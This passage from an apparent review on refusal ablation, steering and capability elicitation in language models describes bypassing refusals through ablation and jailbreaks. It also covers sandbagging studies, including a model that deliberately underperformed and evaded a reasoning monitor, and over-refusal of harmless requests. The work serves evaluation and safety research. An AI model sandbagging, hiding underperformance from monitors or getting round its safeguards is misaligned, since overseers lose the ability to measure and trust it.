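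The other results are exploratory. Fafuła chose the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data, and the choice affects the results. If concessive words also count as signs of doubt, the edited Gemma scores as more doubtful than the original and the edited Qwen as less doubtful. Another registered prediction, that the edit would reduce the number of low-confidence decisions, failed because all four models made almost none.

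Fafuła gives two reasons to doubt the claim, which people sometimes make, that removing refusal simply lets a model express opinions it already held. The unedited models never refused the task, so refusals could not have hidden a more optimistic view. And if the edit had only removed an inhibition, both models should have become more confident, but Gemma's stated confidence fell while Qwen's rose.

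The first argument is strong against the idea that the original models were declining to share their views, but a weaker version of that idea could still be true. Harmless prompts also have some component along the refusal direction (1.4 in the worked example). That component might make a model slightly more cautious without causing a refusal. Ablation removes it too, so the edited models' optimism could come from losing this general caution. The second argument depends partly on a very small change in Gemma's average confidence, although the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Under either explanation, the edit changed decisions that the original models had made without refusing.

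Gemma still made consistent decisions despite its lower stated confidence. In all four models, repeated decisions about the same company and week agreed 91% to 95% of the time. A refusal-ablated model's expressions of doubt may therefore be a poor indicator of how likely it is to change its answer when asked again.

Fafuła also came close to publishing two false results. In a pilot, the original and edited models were compressed in different formats, and the edited one seemed to have stopped expressing doubt. With uncompressed models, Gemma's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction. Later, the edited Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded all of that model's decisions and collected them again. Evaluators who download a refusal-ablated model and compare it with the official release can easily mistake differences in compression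 or formatting files for effects of the edit.

The study covers one task, in Polish, with the models playing one role. One developer made both edited models, using a method that is not fully public. Fafuła also did not compare them with models edited along random or unrelated directions, so almost any edit of similar size might have made the models more optimistic.

### Mathematics and reasoning

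Removing refusal can do more damage when an answer takes many steps. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, examined 16 models but had before-and-after test scores for only three. Across nine combinations of model and editing method, changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Seven of the nine changes were no larger than 1.5 points, and no model lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU.

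The largest drop on GSM8K was from 70.9% to 52.1%, but other edits to the same model left its score within 1.5 points of the original. Removing refusal therefore does not always reduce mathematical ability, although Young suggests that the two may share some of the model's circuits. The main results give the number of remaining refusals for only one of the editing methods, so the edits that preserved math scores may also have removed less refusal. A fair comparison would use edits that remove refusal to the same degree.

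Young edited eight models with the same method, and those that still refused most had also changed most on harmless prompts, with a correlation of 0.87. So if a model still refuses after an edit, that doesn't show that the edit changed little else.

Young attributes the sensitivity of mathematics to small errors that build up over a calculation. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^{20}$. Lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces that probability from 82% to 67%, whereas accuracy on a one-step question would fall by only one percentage point. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

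The same reasoning suggests that ablation should do more damage in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before replying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four of them, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering as soon as the prompt ends, but in a reasoning model the outcome can be settled during the chain of thought. To test whether this happens, the researchers generated up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than replies that followed different chains, so what the model wrote while reasoning affected whether it refused.

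The researchers computed refusal directions from activations at the end of the prompt and from activations during the chain of thought. The two directions had little in common. Ablation made all four models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models.

The intervention also lowered the models' scores on harmless problems. The tests were AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (mixed reasoning puzzles). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. For example, a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 57% and 42%. AIME has only 30 problems, so individual results are noisy, but losses in 10 of 12 cases are hard to attribute to chance.

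Some edited models also failed to finish their answers. Under one version of the edit, GPT-OSS-20B's share of incomplete outputs rose from 2% to 40%, and some of its chains of thought fell into endless loops or gibberish. Reblitz-Richardson had similar trouble with this model. An evaluator who scores unfinished answers as zero will underestimate what such a model knows.

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. But accumulated error could also explain the losses in ability, without any special link between refusal and reasoning. Ablating an unrelated direction with an equally large component would help distinguish the two explanations.

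### Strengthening refusal

Developers can also steer a model towards refusal to make it safer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate project from the data-filtering study described earlier, tried this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Their sparse autoencoder split each activation $x$ into weighted feature directions $d_j$ and an error term $\varepsilon$:

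$$x = \sum_j f_j d_j + \varepsilon$$

The researchers found a feature that was active while the model refused a dangerous request, and held its weight at a chosen value $c$. This changes the activation to

$$x' = x + (c - f_k)\,d_k$$

where $k$ is the refusal feature. On harmless text, $f_k$ is usually close to zero, so the edit adds nearly the full push of $c\,d_k$ to prompts that have nothing to do with refusal. The table compares two strengths of steering with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering.

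| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's answers, so refusals do not explain its low score. The model gave more wrong answers in every broad subject area of MMLU, and it chose option C far more than any other letter. Steering Llama 3.1 8B had a similar effect, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

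The safety prompt made the model more cautious with almost no loss of accuracy, but it raised refusals of harmful prompts much less than steering did. When O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature connected with philosophy, the losses were sometimes even larger, and the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to be active on every prompt, whatever the feature represents.

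Researchers may be able to avoid steering the features with the worst side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, found that statistics computed before steering partly predicted which features would disturb others. The most useful statistics differed from model to model, so researchers still need to test the steered model.

### Reducing over-refusal

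Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that sound dangerous. A developer might want to steer a model away from over-refusal without losing its refusals of harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose three tests of whether such steering is specific, meaning it changes only the behavior it targets.

The general test covers fluency and unrelated abilities. The control test covers closely related behaviour that should stay the same, which here means refusing harmful requests. The robustness test checks whether that behaviour also survives under unfamiliar conditions, such as a jailbreak. For each one, the side effect is the change in a score $m$ between the original model $\mathcal{M}$ and the steered model $\mathcal{M}'$:

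$$\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$$

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to four models. The table gives results before and after difference-in-means steering. Llama Guard 2 classified the replies to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | MMLU | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
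|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% to 92% | 55% to 48% | 97% to 93% | 55% to 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% to 94% | 62% to 59% | 88% to 86% | 60% to 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% to 100% | 49% to 50% | 95% to 87% | 92% to 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% to 81% | 29% to 29% | 92% to 96% | 60% to 44% |

Steering worked as intended on ordinary requests, with the models answering more harmless ones and mostly still handling harmful ones safely. But their safety dropped sharply on jailbreaks. All five methods reduced it in all four models, although a few of the drops were not statistically significant. This happened even though the researchers had included refused harmful requests in the training examples to preserve those refusals.

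To look for a reason, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen2.5 7B's activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes the model towards answering anything in that region will also push it towards answering harmful requests with a jailbreak. This explanation is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot of one layer leaves out most of what distinguishes the requests.

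The same weakness can appear when steering targets a behavior other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on the text they were given when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models still answered accurately without a text to consult, but irrelevant or misleading passages led them to wrong answers more often.

Standard checks would have missed both problems. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks, and most tested only fluency or general ability, if they tested for side effects at all. Two at least partly tested related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

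### Which test detects which side effect

| Side effect | A test that detects it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Harmless questions with known answers, including problems with many steps, counting refusals and unfinished answers separately | Refusal rates, or one-step questions alone |
| Changed style | Repeated decisions on identical prompts that give no reason to refuse, comparing the choices, length and wording | Accuracy and fluency scores |
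| Changed safety behaviour | Harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, plus harmless requests that sound dangerous | Plain harmful requests alone |

Goyal and Daumé's general test would probably have missed the optimism that Fafuła found, because it measures fluency by how predictable the text is, and an optimistic sentence can be as predictable as a cautious one. A shift toward optimism can still distort an evaluation, for example if a grader gives more credit to answers that sound confident.

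Evaluators who deliberately remove a model's refusal of harmful requests need a different control test, one that checks whether the model still corrects false premises and admits when it doesn't know something. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for declining incomplete or impossible requests partly overlapped with those for safety refusals, so ablation could also weaken abstention. The model would then make up answers where it had previously admitted ignorance.

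## How evaluators measure capability in models that refuse

On most capability tests, a refusal costs a model as much as a mistake. If a model answers a share $c$ of all the questions correctly and refuses a share $r$, its capability on the test is

$$c + rb$$

where $b$ is again the share of the refused questions that it could have answered. The evaluator can observe $c$ and $r$ but not $b$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A model that gets 50% right and refuses 30% could therefore have a true score anywhere between 50% and 80%. Evaluators can try to estimate $b$, or they can change the test or the model so that $r$ falls towards zero.

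### A security test with refusal suppressed

The problem is common in cybersecurity, where a request to find a flaw in one's own code can read like a request to attack someone else's. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested whether models do better at legitimate security work when they refuse less. They wrote 30 authorised defensive tasks (classifying vulnerabilities, analysing patches and repairing code), 20 harmless general tasks and 10 misuse requests that fell outside the authorised work. They ran all 60 prompts on 11 versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They scored the replies with a set of rules, mainly by how well they matched a rubric. The table shows seven of the versions, averaged over the three models.

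| Version | Security score (0 to 1) | Security tasks refused | General score (0 to 1) | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Prompt stating that the work is authorised | 0.47 | 11% | 0.75 | 7% |
| Random direction ablated | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions ablated | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 10% |
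| Fine-tuned on harmless general data | 0.50 | 14% | 0.88 | 30% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 13% |

Ablating the refusal direction had little effect on refusals in the security tasks. They fell from about 15 in 90 replies to 10, and ablating a random direction reduced them just as much. Ablating the refusal direction also made the models far more willing to answer misuse requests, but ablating a random direction did not. Isaac and Gervais edited the activations at a selected layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues had ablated at every layer, which may partly explain why so many refusals remained.

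Fine-tuning on security tasks nearly doubled the score, but refusals can't account for most of that gain. Full marks on every task the unedited models refused would have raised their score to at most $0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63$. The rest of the rise to 0.87 must come from better answers to tasks they had already attempted. The 240 training examples may have taught the models some security skills, or just the wording that the rubric rewarded. Isaac and Gervais also tested whether a few code repairs worked, a result that doesn't depend on wording. The fine-tuned version passed two of the four tasks and the unedited version passed one, but four tasks are too few to settle the question.

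The effect of ablation also depended on the prompts. Ablating the refusal direction lowered the largest model's security score from 0.61 to 0.53 in a pilot with 26 prompts, but raised it from 0.39 to 0.54 on the full set. Differences of a few hundredths mean little with models this small and a test this short.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | How it can understate capability | How it can overstate capability |
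|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting refusals separately | The model's replies | The refused questions were easier than the rest | The refused questions were harder, or the evaluator counts them as correct |
| Multiple choice | The model's replies | The model still refuses | The options give answers away |
| Helpful-only model | A version that usually only the developer has | It still refuses sometimes, or comes from an earlier stage of training | Later training weakened the released model |
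| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that trains them | The training examples are poor | The training teaches the task |
| Steering or ablation | The model's activations or weights | The edit damages the model, or refusals survive it | The edited model gets better at exploiting patterns in multiple-choice questions |

### Counting refusals separately

The easiest remedy is to report how many questions the model refused and show how much those refusals could change its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for four biology tests. It gives an ordinary score, $c$, and a refusal-adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success, $c + r$, where $r$ is the share of questions refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the same model for OpenAI, instead leaves out refused questions, which gives $c/(1-r)$. The third column below applies SecureBio's formula to OpenAI's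 figures. The thresholds come from the performance of human experts.

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols, 108 questions | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit lab knowledge, 60 questions | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
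| Unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one of the four where the treatment of refusals determines whether the model passes the threshold. OpenAI's two scores on that test differ by 16 of the 60 questions, which the model either refused or answered only in part. OpenAI concludes that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, whereas the ordinary scores would have put it above only two.

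An evaluator who leaves refusals out of the score assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That assumption is doubtful if the model mostly refuses the most specialised questions, which may also be the hardest. Counting refusals as successes avoids the assumption and gives a true upper bound, provided the evaluator identifies every refusal, but a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. An upper bound can support a cautious decision about one model, but it is a poor measure of progress between models.

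The tacit-knowledge test was also multiple choice. That format almost eliminated refusals in the two small models Epifantsev and colleagues tested, but Astra still declined or only partly answered about a quarter of these questions. Astra reasons before it replies, so its reasoning may have determined whether it would answer before it chose a letter. Evaluators who use multiple choice with current models still need to count refusals.

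### Helpful-only models

Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that refusals were likely to lower scores on three kinds of biology and chemistry test: expert red teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help), trials with human participants, and automated tests on known biological weapons. Several of the reported scores therefore come from an earlier helpful-only version.

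Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable but looser safeguards in areas such as biology. It is not the helpful-only version. Loosening outside safeguards, such as classifiers that block an exchange, does not stop the model itself from refusing.

When a model refuses a task, evaluators can test a helpful-only version to see whether the model also lacks the ability. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused, so that test did not measure its ability. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require.

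OpenAI made a similar comparison on tests of advanced biological design, where it wanted to know whether Astra could help experts create new threats.

| Test | Released model | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

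The helpful-only model did slightly better than the released model on two tests and slightly worse on the third, and it reached none of the thresholds. Refusal therefore probably doesn't explain why the released model missed them.

Helpful-only models also have flaws. Anthropic's version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, although the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Red teamers also found that the model proposed overoptimistic plans and stated figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic says these problems may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so testers may have seen more errors than they would have with the released model. The helpful-only version was also an earlier snapshot, so it could lack some of the ability that later training added.

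Outside evaluators can't use a helpful-only model unless the developer shares it, as OpenAI did with SecureBio. With an open-weight model, they can try to make a rough equivalent by fine-tuning or ablation.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Fine-tuning on examples of compliance can suppress refusal, but it may also teach the model how to do the task. This makes a closed model's score hard to interpret. For an open-weight model, anyone with enough skill and computing power could do the same training after release, so any ability the training adds is part of the risk the developer needs to measure.

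In 2025, before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI applied this reasoning by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and gave the model web browsing for the biology tasks and practice hacking challenges for the security tasks. The fine-tuned versions still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its threshold for high risk in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS.

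A worst-case study of this kind does not need to separate knowledge the model was withholding from knowledge it gained during the study's training, because either could help an attacker. But the study covers only the training its researchers thought of and had the resources to run. A later team with better data or methods might get more out of the same weights, so the result is an estimate of the worst case, not an upper limit.

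### Tests where the hidden ability is known

An ordinary model's true score is unknown, so researchers cannot check whether an elicitation method has found all of its ability. They therefore build models with an ability they have deliberately hidden. This also lets them study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms without refusing, so counting refusals would not reveal it. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose.

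Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Their training data combined two sets of examples:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ \text{weak answer})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x,\ \text{strong answer})\}$$

The weak answers came from a much smaller model, so a locked model's answers without the password looked like failed attempts. The researchers knew how well the locked model performed with the password, so they could measure how much of the lost performance each elicitation method recovered without it.

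Fine-tuning recovered most of the locked ability with very little data. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked ability on other kinds, and even abilities locked with a different password. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the recovered ability.

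Poor demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, worked less well. The locked models trained on them outperformed Llama 7B but remained below their own full ability, however many examples they received. Reinforcement learning could recover most of the remaining ability if the evaluator could recognise good answers and the model's early attempts were good enough to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations.

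### When steering matches fine-tuning

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods and found that fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering by adding a vector could not. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King argue that steering failed because of the type of edit. They used the same kind of affine edit as Marshall and colleagues, which sets the activation's component along a direction $v$ to a chosen value $t$ instead of adding a fixed amount along $v$. They set $t$ to the average component when the model performs honestly; setting $t = 0$ gives ordinary ablation. They applied the edit at a few layers, using a search procedure to select them by their effect on the model's answers.

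They tested the edit on multiple-choice science questions with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For four of these models, the table shows the percentage of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy that each method recovered. Values above 100% mean the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

| Model | Ablation ($t = 0$) | Component set to its unlocked value | Fine-tuning |
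|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34% | 98% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 101% | 100% | 100% |

Across all eleven models, setting the component to its unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. Random edits recovered almost nothing. The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B show why ablation was unpredictable. The model's component along $v$ was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved the component between these values, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply near +31, about 61% of the way. Ablation sets the component to zero, which is only 29% of the way, so it usually left the model locked. An evaluator who tried only ablation would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

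The edit also worked on models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It recovered 94% and 99% of the gap in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. On programming tasks, it recovered at least 92% in three models specialised for code. In Qwen3 4B, a general model, it recovered 39% and made the model worse at programming even with the password.

However, Le and colleagues took the unlocked value from the model's activations with the password present, and an evaluator who had the password could simply use it. Without any information from the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous-knowledge questions. Steering therefore matches fine-tuning only if the evaluator already has a few examples of the model performing honestly. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough, and they could come from a different subject. A direction from school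 science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous knowledge. But a direction from a model prompted to sandbag recovered almost nothing in a model fine-tuned to sandbag.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to avoid needing a password. It compares a locked model's normal behaviour with its behaviour when given the start of its reply. This recovers part of the hidden ability and so provides an imperfect example of honest performance.

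Refusal is easier in this respect because evaluators can use harmless prompts to see what the model's activations look like when it does not refuse. Marshall and colleagues used these activations as their reference. Evaluators can use this reference to work out how far to move the activations, but not to confirm that the edited model is giving its best answers to harmful questions.

Le and colleagues also tested a harder lock, which adds circuit breaking to the password. Their edit failed on it, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, multiple-choice scoring greatly overstated how much usable ability the edit restored. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when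 they counted only coherent correct answers.

Results on models with artificial locks may not apply to models that sandbag because of emergent goals or reasoning about their situation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than these. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to sandbag whenever it recognised an evaluation, without a password. Their edit recovered 99% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, but in a version that sandbagged while writing longer answers, it failed in three of four training runs.

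### What the model takes the test to be

A model's willingness to answer can also depend on the kind of test it infers it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. They collected 500 replies to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to write that someone might be testing it. They did not tell the model that it was being tested.

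| What the reasoning said about a test | Number of replies | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |

Some requests prompt more suspicion than others, so these rates partly reflect differences between requests. When the researchers compared replies to the same requests, the model complied 57.3% of the time when it had mentioned a test of ability and 25.2% when it had mentioned a test of safety.

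To check whether a model's remarks about being tested affect its compliance, researchers took replies in which the model hadn't mentioned a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue. A sentence about testing whether it could follow complex instructions led to 21.9 percentage points more compliance than one about testing its ability to refuse. A similar experiment on OLMo-3 32B found a difference in the same direction. This is good evidence that thinking about the two kinds of test affects compliance differently. It is not good evidence that telling a model it is taking a capability test will stop it from refusing, because replies that mentioned a capability test still included more refusals than replies that mentioned no test.

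Developers already use steering to reduce models' awareness of being tested during safety evaluations. Zhuang and Aranguri found that such steering can change which kinds of remarks models make about being tested, as well as how many. Two evaluations with the same measured reduction in awareness could therefore have different refusal rates.

A model's refusal rate on a safety test is therefore a poor basis for correcting its score on a capability test, as CAISI's two tests of GLM-5.2 also showed. Evaluators need to count refusals on the capability test itself, using the same prompts and settings that produced the score.

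## From compliance to operational uplift

Once evaluators have suppressed a model's refusals, or at least counted them, they know how often it answers. An answer helps someone carry out a task only if it is correct, the person can use it, and the person then manages the work. The chance of succeeding by following the model is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{usable} \mid \text{correct}) \times P(\text{done} \mid \text{usable})$$

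Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The model may comply but invent a figure. A correct answer may be useless to a beginner if it skips a step that experts take for granted or comes alongside wrong answers that look just as good. Someone with perfect instructions may still fail to carry them out, for example by contaminating the sample.

Removing refusal raises only the first term, and if the edit damages the model, it also lowers the second. Suppose the last three terms are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Raising compliance from 10% to 100% then raises a user's chance of success from 1.2% to 12%, so 88% of attempts still fail. The 12% overstates the uplift, because some of the users who succeed would have done so with a search engine.

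### The jailbreak tax

Getting round a refusal can itself make the answer worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that this costs:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{given}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone trained or told it to refuse, and $A_{\text{given}}$ is its accuracy among the answers it gives after the refusal is bypassed. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the tax is $0.20 / 0.80 = 25\%$.

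The measure leaves out unanswered questions because a refusal is a different failure from a wrong answer. An attacker can often retry after a refusal, but may not notice a wrong answer. Suppose a bypass draws answers to 500 of 1,000 questions, and 300 of them are right. Accuracy among the answers is 0.60, so the tax is 25%. Counting the 500 refusals as wrong would lower accuracy to 0.30 and raise the tax to 62.5%, although most of that loss would come from refusals.

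Leaving out refusals understates the loss if the model mostly answers the easier questions. If the original model would have got 90% of those 500 questions right, the true loss on them is a third, not a quarter. Comparing both versions on the same questions would avoid this problem.

### Making models refuse arithmetic

Measuring the tax on real weapons questions would require a version of the model that had never learned to refuse and experts to check every answer. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both requirements by making models refuse questions that already had answer keys: 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, and some competition problems. They told Llama 3.1 models to decline the subject, or fine-tuned them on sample refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's safety training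 made it refuse. They also reworded the same problems to mention unicorns and magic potions, to check whether odd wording alone caused mistakes.

The researchers then tried eight ways of bypassing the refusals. The largest drop in accuracy was 92%, in mathematics. A drop that large would take Llama 3.1 70B from solving 94% of the school problems to about 8%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, some bypasses got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

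Other bypasses, including fine-tuning the model to answer again, caused almost no loss of capability. The models had therefore kept their abilities while refusing, and the losses came from particular bypasses. A bypass's success rate did not clearly indicate how much capability the model lost, so success rates alone would not show which bypasses produced useful answers.

Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lost similar amounts of accuracy when their refusals were bypassed. Harder problems did not consistently increase the loss. The most damaging bypass removed more than 80% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and an even larger share on school maths.

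### Smaller losses in newer models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models. They applied 28 bypasses to five Claude models, testing one of them with and without its maximum thinking effort, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. The table shows average accuracy without and with a bypass for the weakest and strongest configurations, and the share of accuracy lost.

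| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% to 39.1% (39% lost) | 92.4% to 87.3% (6% lost) |
| WMDP biology | 82.2% to 55.1% (33% lost) | 89.9% to 87.8% (2% lost) |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 47.9% to 32.7% (32% lost) | 71.9% to 67.4% (6% lost) |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% to 37.5% (30% lost) | 66.7% to 66.7% (none lost) |
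| CloningScenarios (planning DNA work) | 57.6% to 39.7% (31% lost) | 97.0% to 73.2% (25% lost) |
| Mean loss | 33.1% | 7.7% |

CloningScenarios accounts for most of the loss in Opus 4.6. Without it, the mean loss would be about 3.5%. Although the bypassed Opus 4.6 lost a quarter of its accuracy on CloningScenarios, it still scored 73.2%, compared with 66.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no bypass. A strong model can therefore remain more useful than a weaker one despite a large loss in accuracy.

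Bypasses reduced accuracy more on tests that rely on reasoning than on tests that rely on recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test required by measuring how much the models improved when they could reason before answering. The gain was about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP biology. With bypasses, the models lost an average of 21.8% of their accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP biology. The researchers treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

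A preliminary experiment with longer tasks gave a similar result. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through 30 open-ended biology tasks that required searches and other tools. Nine bypasses lowered its score by 40% on average, though better adapted bypasses might have lowered it less.

Zhu and colleagues nonetheless advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to deploy. The bypass that best evaded Anthropic's deployed safeguards reduced accuracy by less than 5% in each of the three models those safeguards protected.

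### Why the two studies disagree about size

Nikolić and colleagues' headline figure of 92% is the worst result from any bypass, while Zhu and colleagues' 33.1% and 7.7% are averages over 28 bypasses and five tests. Most of Zhu and colleagues' bypasses came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed systems, whereas Nikolić and colleagues' came mainly from academic papers.

The type of question also affects the measured tax. A model that can no longer solve a maths problem will usually score zero on it, but one that guesses among four options will still be right about a quarter of the time. For a model that normally scores 80%, pure guessing would mean a tax of 69%, so multiple-choice tests are less likely to show extreme losses.

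Zhu and colleagues also scored every question in each test and counted missing answers as wrong, which can make the loss look larger than it would under Nikolić and colleagues' measure. But they tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would do the same. This makes a bypassed model look as capable as it can, although they scored the unbypassed model the same way.

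The two studies' results on model strength may be compatible. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the earlier study, normally scored 82.8% on WMDP biology, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest in the later one, scored 82.2%. By this rough measure, the later study starts about where the earlier one stopped, so losses could stay high up to that level and shrink above it. But Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the decline in losses could also be partly due to how Anthropic trains them.

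Both studies use substitutes for dangerous requests. Most of the refusals that Nikolić and colleagues studied were artificial, and Zhu and colleagues used questions that the models would have answered anyway. Neither study directly shows how much accuracy a model loses when a bypass makes it answer a question about weapons.

### Altered prompts and altered activations

Most of these losses come from changing the prompt. The model has to process the bypass as well as the question, and Zhu and colleagues found that the loss grew with the amount of text a bypass added. Directional ablation adds no text, so the refusal-ablated model receives the question as the user wrote it.

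Ablation can still lower accuracy by changing the activations the model uses to work out its answer. That loss depends on the direction, the layers and the strength of the edit, none of which has a counterpart in an altered prompt. A tax of 8% or 92% measured with prompts therefore can't be used to estimate the loss from ablation, or even to set an upper or lower limit on it.

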